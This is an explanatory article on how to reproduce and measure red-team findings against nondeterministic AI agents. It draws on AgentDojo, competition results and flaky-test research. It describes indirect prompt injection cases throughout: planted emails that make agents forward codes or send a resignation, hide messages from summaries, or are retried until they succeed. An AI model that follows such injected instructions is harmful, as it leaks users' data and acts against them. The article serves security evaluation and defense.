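# Reproducing Red-Team Findings Against Nondeterministic Tool-Using AI Agents

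## Agents, red-team findings and attack success rates

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, reads the results, and repeats this until it has finished its task. A red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. Red teams that attack agents often find that the same attack on the same agent works in one run and fails in the next. An attack can therefore fail when repeated even if the original finding was true, so reproducing a finding takes more than one repeat.

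### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold, which is the program around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the user's computer, and sends all of this to the model as a prompt. The model generates its reply in tokens (short pieces of text), sampling each one from a range of possible continuations. The reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, e.g., to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls until the model replies with a message.

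A run is one execution of this kind, from a defined starting state to the end. Its trajectory is the full ordered record of model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Bolin, like many writers in 2026, calls the scaffold a "harness". In software testing, however, a test harness is an older term for the evaluator's program that sets up the environment, starts the runs, records them and scores them. "Scaffold" is therefore the safer name for the program around the model.

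The loop has two consequences for security. First, tool results enter the same prompt as the user's instructions, so a stranger's text can end up a few lines below the user's. Second, the final message is only part of what an agent produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. An email agent's equivalent is the mail it sends, whether or not its final message mentions that mail.

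### Red teaming and prompt injection

Red teaming began in the military and spread to cybersecurity and then to AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the AI version in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming started as an exercise in critical thinking but has become too narrow in AI, where teams mostly look for flaws in individual models and neglect how models, users and their surroundings interact. This objection has some force for agents, because their failures depend on the model, its scaffold, its tools and the data those tools return. A finding about an agent, meaning a claim that a specified attack makes a specified agent do a specified harmful thing,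 has to cover all of these.

Prompt injection is the attack that red teams most often try on agents. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning traces it to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who controls some of the data can insert instructions into it. NIST compares this with SQL injection, in which a database executes text that it should only have stored. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and the user is often the victim.

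Indirect attacks appear to be more effective against agents than direct ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models across 44 simulated deployments. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled comparison.

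Red teams have also automated the search for attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its own browser agent. One attack the model found was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI staged that case as a demonstration, but criminals have begun using the same idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

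### AgentDojo, a typical test environment

Red teams rarely need a real inbox for this work. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated environment that researchers still use widely, and its structure illustrates how such tests generally work.

The four environments in AgentDojo are an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state and a set of simulated tools that read and change it. In the workspace, the state consists of an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive filled with dummy data. The data contains placeholders for the attacker's text, e.g., in the body of an email. A user task is an ordinary instruction, such as summarising the appointments on a given day. An injection task is the attacker's goal. One injection task in the workspace is to send a security code from the user's inbox to an outside address.

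Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which make 240 pairs. In the first version, the four environments had 629 pairs in total. Each pair is close to what a red team would call a scenario, meaning one combination of user task, environment, attack goal and place where the attacker's text enters. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also uses the "hijacking scenario" as its basic unit of testing.

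When a run ends, a short function inspects the environment and returns true or false. In the security code example, it would look for an email to the attacker's address containing that code. A separate check tests whether the agent also completed the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues chose programmed checks over a language model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

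AgentDojo can also give the agent an injection task directly, as though the user had asked for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this feature as a baseline for what the agent can achieve at all. Without such a baseline, an incompetent agent can look secure. In the 2024 tests, Command R+ solved about a quarter of the user tasks without an attack and carried out the attacker's goal in under 1% of the pairs. GPT-4o, the second most capable model in those tests, solved 69% of the user tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of the pairs. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after they start following the injected instructions.

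These models are now old, but AgentDojo is still in use. By 2026 it offered more than 900 pairs. CAISI has added injection tasks for running a malicious program, copying out user data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to test 13 models from six providers, and judged success by the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls.

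### The attack success rate

The usual summary of such tests is the attack success rate (ASR). In its simplest form it is the number of successes divided by the number of tries:

ASR = successful attacks / attacks tried

In AgentDojo, each try pairs a user task with an injection task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. GPT-4o's 48% therefore means that attacks succeeded on about 300 of the 629 pairs. CAISI notes that AgentDojo scores each attack on a single attempt, so the figure doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed in a particular scenario. That probability might be close to zero for one pair and close to one for another, and estimating it requires running the same scenario many times.

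The choice of denominator can change an attack success rate several-fold. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, of which 8,648 succeeded. The paper divides successes by attempts, which gives 3.2% overall and between 0.5% and 8.5% for individual models. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8% overall. The organisers of the 2025 competition divided by user sessions and reported 12.7%, although the roughly 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts. The difference in units probably explains most of the gap between the two competitions' reported rates.

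Red teams also choose what counts as a success, which determines the numerator of the attack success rate. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, roughly 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, and about half of those also met the conditions on the final message. Counting the action alone would have nearly doubled the reported rate.

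An ASR also depends on the attack as well as the agent. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

### Eight successes in twenty runs

In a hypothetical example, a company offers an email assistant, an agent that can list, read and send messages. A user asks it to summarise an inbox of mostly ordinary messages, which also holds one with a login code for another service and one from an attacker. The attacker's message contains instructions meant to make the assistant forward the code to an address the attacker controls. The red team counts a run as a success if the assistant sends the code to that address.

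At the start of a run, the model requests a list of messages and the scaffold fetches it. The model then requests the messages themselves, and the attacker's text enters the prompt with them. The model may summarise that text like any other message, or it may call the send tool and pass the code on. Even if it sends the code, the user may well receive an ordinary summary of the morning's mail and notice nothing. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues included a similar scenario, in which a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark an urgent deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary.

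The red team gives the assistant the same request and the same inbox 20 times, and the code reaches the attacker in 8 of those runs.

The company's developer receives the report, sets up the inbox, runs the attack once and gets a harmless summary, then closes the ticket as "cannot reproduce". But 12 of the red team's own 20 runs also ended harmlessly, so a single run was more likely to be harmless than not, even if the report is entirely correct. (Software engineers have a related problem with flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same version of the code.) Dziemian and colleagues found the same problem with real attacks. They reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their competition, and many failed against the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, the rerun success rate was 50% or more, so as many as half of the reruns could still fail.

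A researcher reads the same report and writes that the assistant has an attack success rate of 40%. The arithmetic is right, but 20 runs are few, and another 20 could easily give 6 successes or 11. The researcher also leaves out that every run used the same wording of one message, in one inbox, with one user request. A reader who sets this 40% beside GPT-4o's 48% in AgentDojo would be comparing repeated runs of a single scenario with single runs of 629 different scenarios.

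An attacker doesn't need a precise rate. Email costs almost nothing to send, and if the user asks for a summary every morning, the attacker can send a new message every night and get another attempt each day. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that a week passes without a leak is under 3%. When CAISI repeated five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. For the attacker, the 12 failures mean a delay of a day or two, provided that nobody notices the messages or changes the assistant in the meantime.

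The developer wants to know whether the attack will work on a given try, the researcher how often it works, and the attacker whether it will ever work. All three have the same 8 successes and 12 failures, but the report doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the test under the same conditions. The developer may have got a harmless summary because they ran a newer version of the model or used an inbox in which the login code had already expired, rather than by chance. What must the red team hold fixed, how many times must it repeat the attack, and what must it disclose so that somebody else can check the finding?

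## What flaky software tests teach, and where the comparison fails

Software engineers were dealing with inconsistent test results long before AI agents existed. A large program has thousands of automated tests, each checking one piece of its behaviour, and developers rerun them after every change. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, they look for the fault in today's change. This reasoning is unreliable for flaky tests, which can fail even when the change was harmless. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) draw the parallel with agents, writing that when an agent fails a test, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, chance in the model's sampling, a condition in the environment or some mixture of these. The developer of the email assistant has this problem, because their one run was harmless but the red team found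 leaks in 8 of 20.

Flaky tests are common even in well-run projects. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test, so a new failure was usually weak evidence that somebody had just broken the code. A later analysis by Google found that larger tests, such as those that used more memory or more libraries, were more likely to be flaky. An agent run is a very large test, since it involves a model, a scaffold, several tools and often somebody else's server.

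### Why tests become flaky

Luo, Hariri and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), searched the version history of Apache Software Foundation projects for changes whose descriptions contained "intermit" or "flak". They inspected 201 likely fixes from 51 projects and could classify the cause in 161. Three causes accounted for more than three quarters of those.

The most common cause, with 74 fixes, was async wait, in which a test starts something that takes time and uses the result before it is ready. One test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it failed if the server was slow. The developers replaced the fixed pause with a wait until the server responded, and set an overall limit of three minutes. Another 32 fixes dealt with concurrency, where parts of a program that run at the same time interfere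 with one another. The third cause, with 19 fixes, was test order dependency, in which a test's result depends on which tests ran before it. In the data-processing system Hadoop, one test wrote a file that several others read. The developers had assumed that this test would always run first, but the test runner guaranteed no order, and any reading test that ran earlier failed.

Only 4 of the fixes involved random numbers. Most of the other failures looked random because developers had overlooked some condition that varied, such as the speed of a server or a file left over from another test.

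Many of the failures also pointed to real bugs. In 24% of the classified cases, developers changed the code under test as well as the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a real bug, which comes to roughly 36 of the 161 cases. Luo and colleagues therefore advise developers not to remove or disable flaky tests.

### Reruns and test order

The usual response to a suspicious failure is to run the test again. At the time of Luo and colleagues' study, Google reran a failing test ten times on the same code and labelled it flaky if it passed even once. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar rule in the Chromium browser project, whose system reruns a failing test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the failure doesn't block the new version.

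In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) studied how many reruns it takes to show that a test failure is flaky. They ran the test suites of a set of Java projects 4,000 times each and found 107 flaky tests, with a median failure rate below 0.5%. The failures tended to come in short bursts, and about 88% of the tests never failed more than five times in a row. They conclude that five reruns or fewer are usually enough, but that the tests which need more than five often need far more than ten.

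*230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study in which the rerun feature built into Maven, a common tool for building Java programs, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. This is probably partly because an immediate rerun may well run into the same problem, such as a slow server or a full disk. Giving conditions a chance to change therefore matters more than the number of reruns.

Lam and colleagues then ran each of the 107 tests 4,000 times on its own, and only 50 were still flaky. One of the 50 had to start a server and finish within 1.5 seconds. It failed in 39.1% of runs on its own but in 10.9% of runs within its suite, where its failure rate ranged from 0% to 20.1% depending on test order. These rates differed because Java speeds up code that it has already run several times. If earlier tests had used the same code, the server started faster and the test met its deadline.

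Software engineers had used "order-dependent" for tests that always fail in some orders and always pass in others. Lam and colleagues showed that order can also change how often a test fails without determining whether it fails. Of the 98 tests they could compare across at least three orders, 70 had failure rates that differed significantly between orders. They advise dividing a fixed number of runs among many orders, with a few runs in each, because many runs in one order can miss a flaky test. To get a failure worth studying, they recommend running the test alone, since more than half of 50 tests failed more often that way.

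This advice also applies to the email assistant. The red team ran one inbox 20 times, with the attacker's message always in the same place. Like the Java test's 39.1%, the assistant's 40% could be correct for that arrangement but a poor guide to others. Four runs in each of five arrangements would give a less precise rate for each one, but would be more likely to show that the arrangement matters.

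Another case from Lam and colleagues shows that an overall failure rate can hide a predictable pattern. Three tests each claimed a network port on every run and recorded the claim in a file that was never deleted. The researchers ran the suite in batches of 100, each on a fresh virtual machine. The 152 available ports ran out during the 51st run, and all three tests failed from the 52nd onwards. Their overall failure rates were 49% or 50%, which looks random, but anyone who knew the run number could have predicted every result. If the red team's 8 leaks were in runs 13 to 20, they may have a similar cause, such as the assistant keeping a memory of earlier sessions. A report should list the outcomes in order, because a total of 8 in 20 doesn't show this pattern.

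### Failures that share a cause

Flaky tests also fail together. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, used records of 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects, with 810 flaky tests between them. For each pair of tests in a project they compared the set of runs in which the first failed, A, with the set in which the second failed, B, using the Jaccard distance:

J(A, B) = 1 − (runs in both A and B) / (runs in A or B or both)

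A distance of 0 means the two tests always failed in the same runs, and 1 means they never failed together. If one test failed in three runs and another failed in the same three and two more, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Parry and colleagues grouped tests with small distances and found that 75% of the flaky tests belonged to a cluster, and that clusters averaged 13.5 tests. In one cluster, two login tests failed in the same 8 runs out of 10,000 because a server had refused the connection. Network trouble contributed to failures in 25 of the 45 clusters, and an unstable outside service or library contributed in 14.

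The clusters came from only 10 of the 22 projects that had flaky tests, so shared causes aren't universal. Where they exist, they change how much evidence a batch of results provides. Suppose a red team tries 30 attack scenarios in one afternoon while the test mail server is down. All 30 attacks may fail because of the outage, in which case they aren't 30 separate signs that the assistant is secure.

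### The same causes in agent runs

Each of the ten causes that Luo and colleagues identified has a counterpart in agent runs. The bracketed numbers are their counts of fixes, which add up to slightly more than 161, presumably because a couple of fixes had two causes.

| Cause | In a software test | In an agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Async wait (74) | The test uses a result before it is ready | The agent lists the inbox before the attacker's message arrives |
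| Concurrency (32) | Two threads change the same data | Two parallel runs change the same mailbox |
| Test order (19) | An earlier test leaves a file behind | An earlier run leaves a memory or a sent message behind |
| Resource leak (11) | The program never releases its connections | Earlier runs use up the quota for a tool |
| Network (10) | A connection fails | A tool call returns a server error |
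| Time (5) | The date changes at midnight | The login code expires |
| Input and output (4) | Another part of the program still has the file open | An attachment is still locked when the agent opens it |
| Randomness (4) | The test overlooks a rare random value | The model samples different tokens |
| Floating point (3) | Rounding changes a result | Rounding changes which token the model picks |
| Unordered collections (1) | Items come back in a different order | A search lists the messages in a different order |

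Nobody appears to have counted these causes for agents as Luo and colleagues did for tests, and the proportions are surely different, since every agent run involves sampling from a model. Several studies report individual causes. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that web agents meet slow pages, timeouts and occasional server errors, and that two runs with almost the same overall score can disagree on many individual tasks. Some of the agents it discusses also learn as they go, so their state changes during the evaluation, a new form of order dependence. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, lists search ordering among its sources of variation, along with commercial models whose inner workings the tester can't see. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) adds that live websites vary by design, because their owners run experiments on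 visitors, personalise pages and slow down or block automated traffic.

*ContractBench* (2026) best shows how unevenly such variation can be spread. It ran several models three times on each of 33 tasks, using a simulated clock to remove accidental differences in timing. Eight tasks accounted for most of the disagreement between runs, and the other 25 were close to deterministic. The tasks that varied involved constraints such as expiring access tokens or limits on how often the agent may call a service, where a slightly different choice by the agent could decide the outcome. A red team whose attack depends on a login code valid for ten minutes should expect the same kind of variation.

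Time limits can also change what a run appears to show. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found defects in 28 of them, even though people had reviewed the tasks extensively before release. In 43% of the defective tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. In the repaired version, more than half of the failed runs had run out of time. With a longer limit, a gap of 20 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, GPT 5.4, disappeared. In an attack test, a time limit that ended a run just before the assistant sent the code would make the agent look safer than it is, because the test harness would record the run as harmless.

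Researchers disagree about how to count runs disrupted by infrastructure problems. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) regrades and excludes runs in which the sandbox timed out, the scoring program broke or the model's provider stalled for more than 90 seconds. *ContractBench* counts a run that hits a rate limit as a failure. Both choices make sense, because handling rate limits is part of what *ContractBench* measures, whereas a provider's outage isn't evidence about the agent. If the mail tool had crashed in 4 of the assistant's 12 harmless runs before the attacker's message reached the model, excluding those 4 would raise the attack's success rate from 8 of 20 runs (40%) to 8 of 16 (50%). The red team should settle the rule for excluding runs before it sees the results, since otherwise it will be tempted to examine only the runs whose results disappoint it.

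### One leak is enough

The comparison has held up well so far, but it fails on the rerun rule. When a failing test passes on a rerun, the developer has some reason to think the failure came from the test or its environment rather than the code. A red-team finding is about what the agent can do, so one real leak is enough to prove it, and a later harmless run doesn't disprove it.

Suppose the assistant's developer adopted the Chromium rule, treated a leak as a failed test, and acted only if the attack also succeeded in all five reruns. If each run independently had a 40% chance of success, all five would succeed about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), so the developer would dismiss a true finding about 99% of the time. With Google's ten reruns, the developer would have about a 40% chance of dismissing even an attack that succeeds in 95% of runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.4).

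This rule makes software teams miss real faults too. Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 Chromium builds and found that tests which were flaky at some other time had revealed more than a third of all regression faults (faults that a recent change had introduced). A developer who ignored every failure of a known flaky test would have missed them. Micco warns that developers sometimes dismiss a failure as flaky and later discover that it was genuine. Google (2016) told a reader that it kept no accurate count of how often its flaky tests came from real faults in the code. Teams accept these losses because they would otherwise spend their days chasing false alarms, and because most of the faults they miss are ordinary bugs that somebody can fix later, whereas a leaked login code is harder to undo.

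The leak does have to be real, though, and the study of flaky tests helps here too. If nobody empties the sent-mail folder between runs, a program that looks there for the code will find the message from run 3 and also count run 4 as a success. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a different, hypothetical case in which an agent writes a tool to look for crashes in a target program, the tool itself crashes, and the benchmark credits the agent with finding a vulnerability. The right response to a surprising success is therefore to read that run's trajectory and check that the agent called the send tool with the code in the message. Reruns help estimate how often the leak happens, but they are a poor way to confirm that it happened in that run.

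### Randomness by design

A flaky test usually has a defect that developers can remove, and doing so ended the flakiness in the HBase test. An agent's model samples its output, so some variation would remain even in a perfectly controlled environment. In *AgentAssay*, a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change, Bhardwaj (2026) makes this the central difference. Bhardwaj argues that software engineers treat flakiness as a defect to eliminate, whereas agent tests must accommodate nondeterminism as a feature. *AgentAssay* therefore tests whether an agent behaves acceptably with at least a chosen probability, and it adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail for cases with too few runs to tell.

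The third verdict, "inconclusive", is an improvement because it describes the developer's single harmless run much better than "cannot reproduce" does. Bhardwaj is also right that a test can't require identical output from an agent, which may summarise the same inbox well in many ways.

But the contrast with ordinary software is weaker than Bhardwaj suggests. Luo and colleagues had already pointed out that nondeterministic code may have several correct behaviours and no bug. If a test accepts only some of them, the test is at fault and should be changed to accept them all. An agent test can likewise allow for different wordings of the summary by checking only the agent's actions.

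The word "feature" is also too broad. The assistant's designers wanted it to vary its phrasing, and may have wanted it to try different approaches to a hard task, but they never wanted it to send login codes to strangers. The leak is a defect whether it happens in 40% of runs or in all of them, and sampling only affects which runs reveal it. Much of the remaining variation may come from the causes in the table, which a red team can often find and control. *AgentAssay*'s approach also needs care when the behaviour being tested for is harmful. With a required pass probability of 90%, an assistant that leaked the code in one run out of twenty would pass. Bhardwaj leaves the threshold to the user, and a security team would have to set it far higher than a team checking that support tickets reach the right department.

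Removing the randomness therefore wouldn't repair the assistant. The aim with a flaky test is usually a stable result, but the aim here is for the agent not to carry out the attack, however the attacker words it. A developer could lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it samples, until nearly every run of this attack ended the same way. If that outcome were harmless, the ticket would be closed, and a slightly different message might then leak the code nearly every time. Low temperature doesn't guarantee stable results either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that coding agents' scores still varied between runs at a temperature of 0.

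### An attacker chooses when to try

An attacker is trying to cause a failure, unlike the slow servers and full disks behind flaky tests, so a failure rate means something different in red-teaming than in software testing.

Lam and colleagues traced four of their flaky tests to the clock. The tests filled their data with random numbers derived from the current time, and two that the researchers examined in detail failed only if they started between roughly 58 minutes 20 seconds and 59 minutes 55 seconds past the hour. Someone who started them at arbitrary times would see a failure rate of about 2.6% and might decide to tolerate it, but an opponent who knew about the window could make them fail every time. An opponent who could choose the order of the tests could also raise the failure rate of the Java test with the 1.5-second deadline, from an average of 10.9% within the suite to 20.1%.

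An attacker who sends an email controls when it arrives, its subject line and, to some extent, its position in the inbox. If the assistant is more easily fooled when the attacker's message comes first, an average over all positions understates the risk from an attacker who knows this. The average is still the right figure for a team that wants to know how the assistant handles typical mail. For a determined attacker, the highest success rate among the conditions the attacker can create is more informative. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* similarly recommends that evaluators report the worst case and the frequency of security failures alongside the mean.

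The attacker also decides how many times to try. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes between tools that need to succeed only once in several attempts and agents that must succeed every time. Both conditions apply to the same runs in an attack, because the attacker needs only one leak and the user needs every run to be safe. A test that fails 0.5% of the time, which is above the median for Lam and colleagues' flaky tests, would hardly be noticed in a software project. An attack with the same success rate, sent to 500 people with the same assistant, has about a 92% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) if the attempts are independent.

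The 500 attempts may not be independent, because all 500 assistants probably run the same model behind the same filters. Parry and colleagues' clusters illustrate how a shared component can cause failures to occur together. If the provider's filter detects the message, all 500 attempts may fail, and if the filter is down for an hour, a large share of them may succeed. The attacker can wait for such an outage or send a few messages every day until one occurs.

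## Four things "reproduced" can mean

The developer closed the ticket on the email assistant as "cannot reproduce" after one harmless run. Suppose four others look into the same report. Each could write "reproduced" on the ticket, but they test four different claims. An engineer replays the record of run 3 and sees the login code leak again. A tester sends the same message to the same assistant 20 more times and counts 7 leaks. Another red team starts from scratch, follows the original team's method and writes its own message that works. A customer tries the original message on a different company's assistant, and it works there too.

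| Term | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | An engineer can reconstruct the recorded trajectory | A record of every model output and tool result, and a check that the rebuilt run matches it |
| Repetition | The same attack in the same set-up succeeds at a similar rate | Many new runs with the model live, in a set-up described well enough to rebuild |
| Rediscovery | The same search method finds a working attack again | Several new searches with the same budget, none of which starts from the earlier attack |
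| Carry-over | The attack works in another set-up | New runs in that set-up, and a list of what changed |

None of these guarantees any of the others.

### Replay

In a full replay, the engineer restarts the scaffold but supplies each model output and tool result from the record, so the replay provides little evidence about the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording every input that could vary, and treats the model call as the only one that nobody can make deterministic. *Chronicle* (2026) replayed six recorded agent failures 20 times each without calling the model, and got identical runs every time. If run 3 of the email assistant replays identically 20 times out of 20, that doesn't show a leak rate of 100%, because the replays don't call the model.

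How closely a replay has to match is less obvious. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to replay 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. When they restored the declared settings, 42 runs matched in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Ignoring the printed output reduced that gap of 26 runs to four. For a leaked login code, this looser standard may be enough, since sending the same email to the same address matters more than matching every line of output. The looser standard has a risk, however, as Liu and Lu also found four cases in which the stored data differed although the outputs and test results matched.

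### Repetition

Repetition needs new runs in which the model makes its own choices. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 failures of multi-agent systems on web tasks and restarted each task three times, with the same model at a temperature of 0. The same failure recurred in 68% of the reruns. If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring, about 31% (0.68³) would have recurred in all three reruns. In fact 41% did, so some failures must be much more repeatable than others. These were ordinary failures rather than attacks, but an attacked agent has the same sources of variation.

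A steady total can hide a lot of this variation. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks hidden in "skills", packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It ran the same 60 attack cases, ten from each of six risk domains, three times on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and 25, 25 and 29 attacks succeeded. Across the three runs, successes went from 2 to 6 to 6 in the domain that covers corrupted outputs and leaked data, and from 4 to 1 to 3 in the domain that covers poisoned knowledge sources and software dependencies.

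The first two runs had the same total only because gains in some domains cancelled losses in others. The domain counts imply that at least 12 of the 60 cases changed outcome between those two runs. The real number may be higher, since a domain's count stays the same if one case starts to succeed and another stops. Jin and colleagues reasonably conclude that their overall rate is fairly stable, but a developer who has to fix one particular attack can't assume that its outcome is stable too.

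Repetition can succeed when replay fails. The tester's 7 leaks in 20 runs are close to the original 8, but perhaps none of the 7 trajectories matches a recorded one, because the assistant opened the messages in another order or worded its summary differently. Conversely, the record of run 3 will still replay after the provider has withdrawn the model and nobody can repeat the test.

### Rediscovery

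The email attack succeeds in 40% of runs, but that rate doesn't measure how hard the attack was to find. The red team may have written the message in an hour or after three weeks of failures. If another team uses the same method for three weeks and finds nothing, the original message still works as often as before, but the method looks less reliable and the attack harder for a stranger to invent.

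Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, measured something close to this, with the agent as the attacker. They gave an agent the patches for 100 known Linux kernel bugs and asked it to write, for each bug, a program that would crash the unpatched kernel. The agent succeeded on 56 bugs, and on 52 when they repeated the whole experiment with identical settings.

The two totals are close, but the agent succeeded on 11 bugs only in the first round and 7 only in the second, so a fifth of the first round's successes did not recur. Still, chance mattered less than the totals alone would suggest. If every bug had been equally hard, the agent would have succeeded on about 29 in both rounds and 79 in at least one, but the actual figures were 45 and 63. Pu and colleagues then retried the 37 bugs the agent had failed on in both rounds. It succeeded on one more, and further attempts added none.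 The agent could apparently do most of the bugs either nearly always or nearly never, and chance decided the outcome for a minority.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, examined whether agents that succeed twice exploit the same vulnerability both times. They had five coding agents attack 13 Android apps, with two independent attempts at each of 250 combinations of agent, app, attacker type and source-code access. Both attempts succeeded in 47 combinations, and only one succeeded in another 30. The researchers could compare the vulnerabilities in 44 of the 47 double successes, and they matched in 42. The agents' programs varied much more than the vulnerabilities they exploited. A red team that reruns its search on the email assistant can likewise expect different wording that exploits the same flaw.

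The type of attack also mattered. After a successful first attempt, the second succeeded in 20 of 22 combinations when the attacker worked through the app's server, but in 27 of 41 when the attacker had to install a malicious app on the victim's phone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that timing and set-up vary more in attacks between apps. They scored every attempt by running the saved exploit against a fresh copy of the app. They call this replay, but it is closer to repetition in the sense used here because the exploit acts on a live target.

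Automated searches can vary even more. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the states it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They used it to look for prompt injections against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Ten of their 28 runs tested the effect of the random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. They tried five seeds with each of two versions of the search, which differed in how they decided whether two states were the same:

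| How the search compared states | Alerts with each of the five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| By tool names only | 2, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| By tool names, arguments, outputs and user messages | 16, 0, 1, 4, 2 | 4.6 |

The eightfold spread that Bhatt and colleagues attribute to the seeds is actually the difference between the two versions on the same seed, where the more detailed version produced 16 alerts and the other produced 2. The spread between seeds was wider, from 0 to 16 alerts in the detailed version. Without the seed that produced 16, both versions average exactly 1.75. A researcher who had tried only that seed would have concluded from a single search that the detailed version was eight times better.

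Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70–90% of the alerts in their experiments were false positives, so most of these alerts were probably false. Their warning against relying on one seed is sound, but they give no count of verified attacks for the ten seed runs, so we can't tell from the study how often the search would find a working attack again.

### Carry-over

Carry-over is about whether an attack still works when the set-up changes, such as with a new model, scaffold, set of tools or inbox. Researchers have mostly studied transfer between models, but the scaffold can matter too. In Jin and colleagues' full set of 155 cases, attacks on the model GLM-5.1 succeeded 50.3% of the time in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With another model, MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were almost the same, at 33.5% in Codex and 34.2% in Claude Code. An evaluator who knows how often an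 attack succeeds against a model in one scaffold therefore can't assume much about how often it will succeed in another.

People often test carry-over when they mean to test repetition. If the email assistant's developer used a newer model or a different inbox, the one harmless run shows at most that the attack didn't carry over. Others may still be able to repeat it in the original set-up. Conversely, if a developer blocks the exact message, nobody can repeat the attack on the original assistant, but the same message may still work on a competitor's.

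### Whether it can happen and how often

"The assistant can leak a login code" is an existence claim, which one real leak proves, while "The assistant leaks the code in 40% of runs" is a rate claim. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teams traditionally looked for weaknesses but increasingly publish rates. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of the probability of success over a defined range of attack goals and under defined conditions. If a report doesn't define those goals and conditions, its readers don't know what the 40% estimates. The existence claim needs only a description of the set-up in which the leak occurred.

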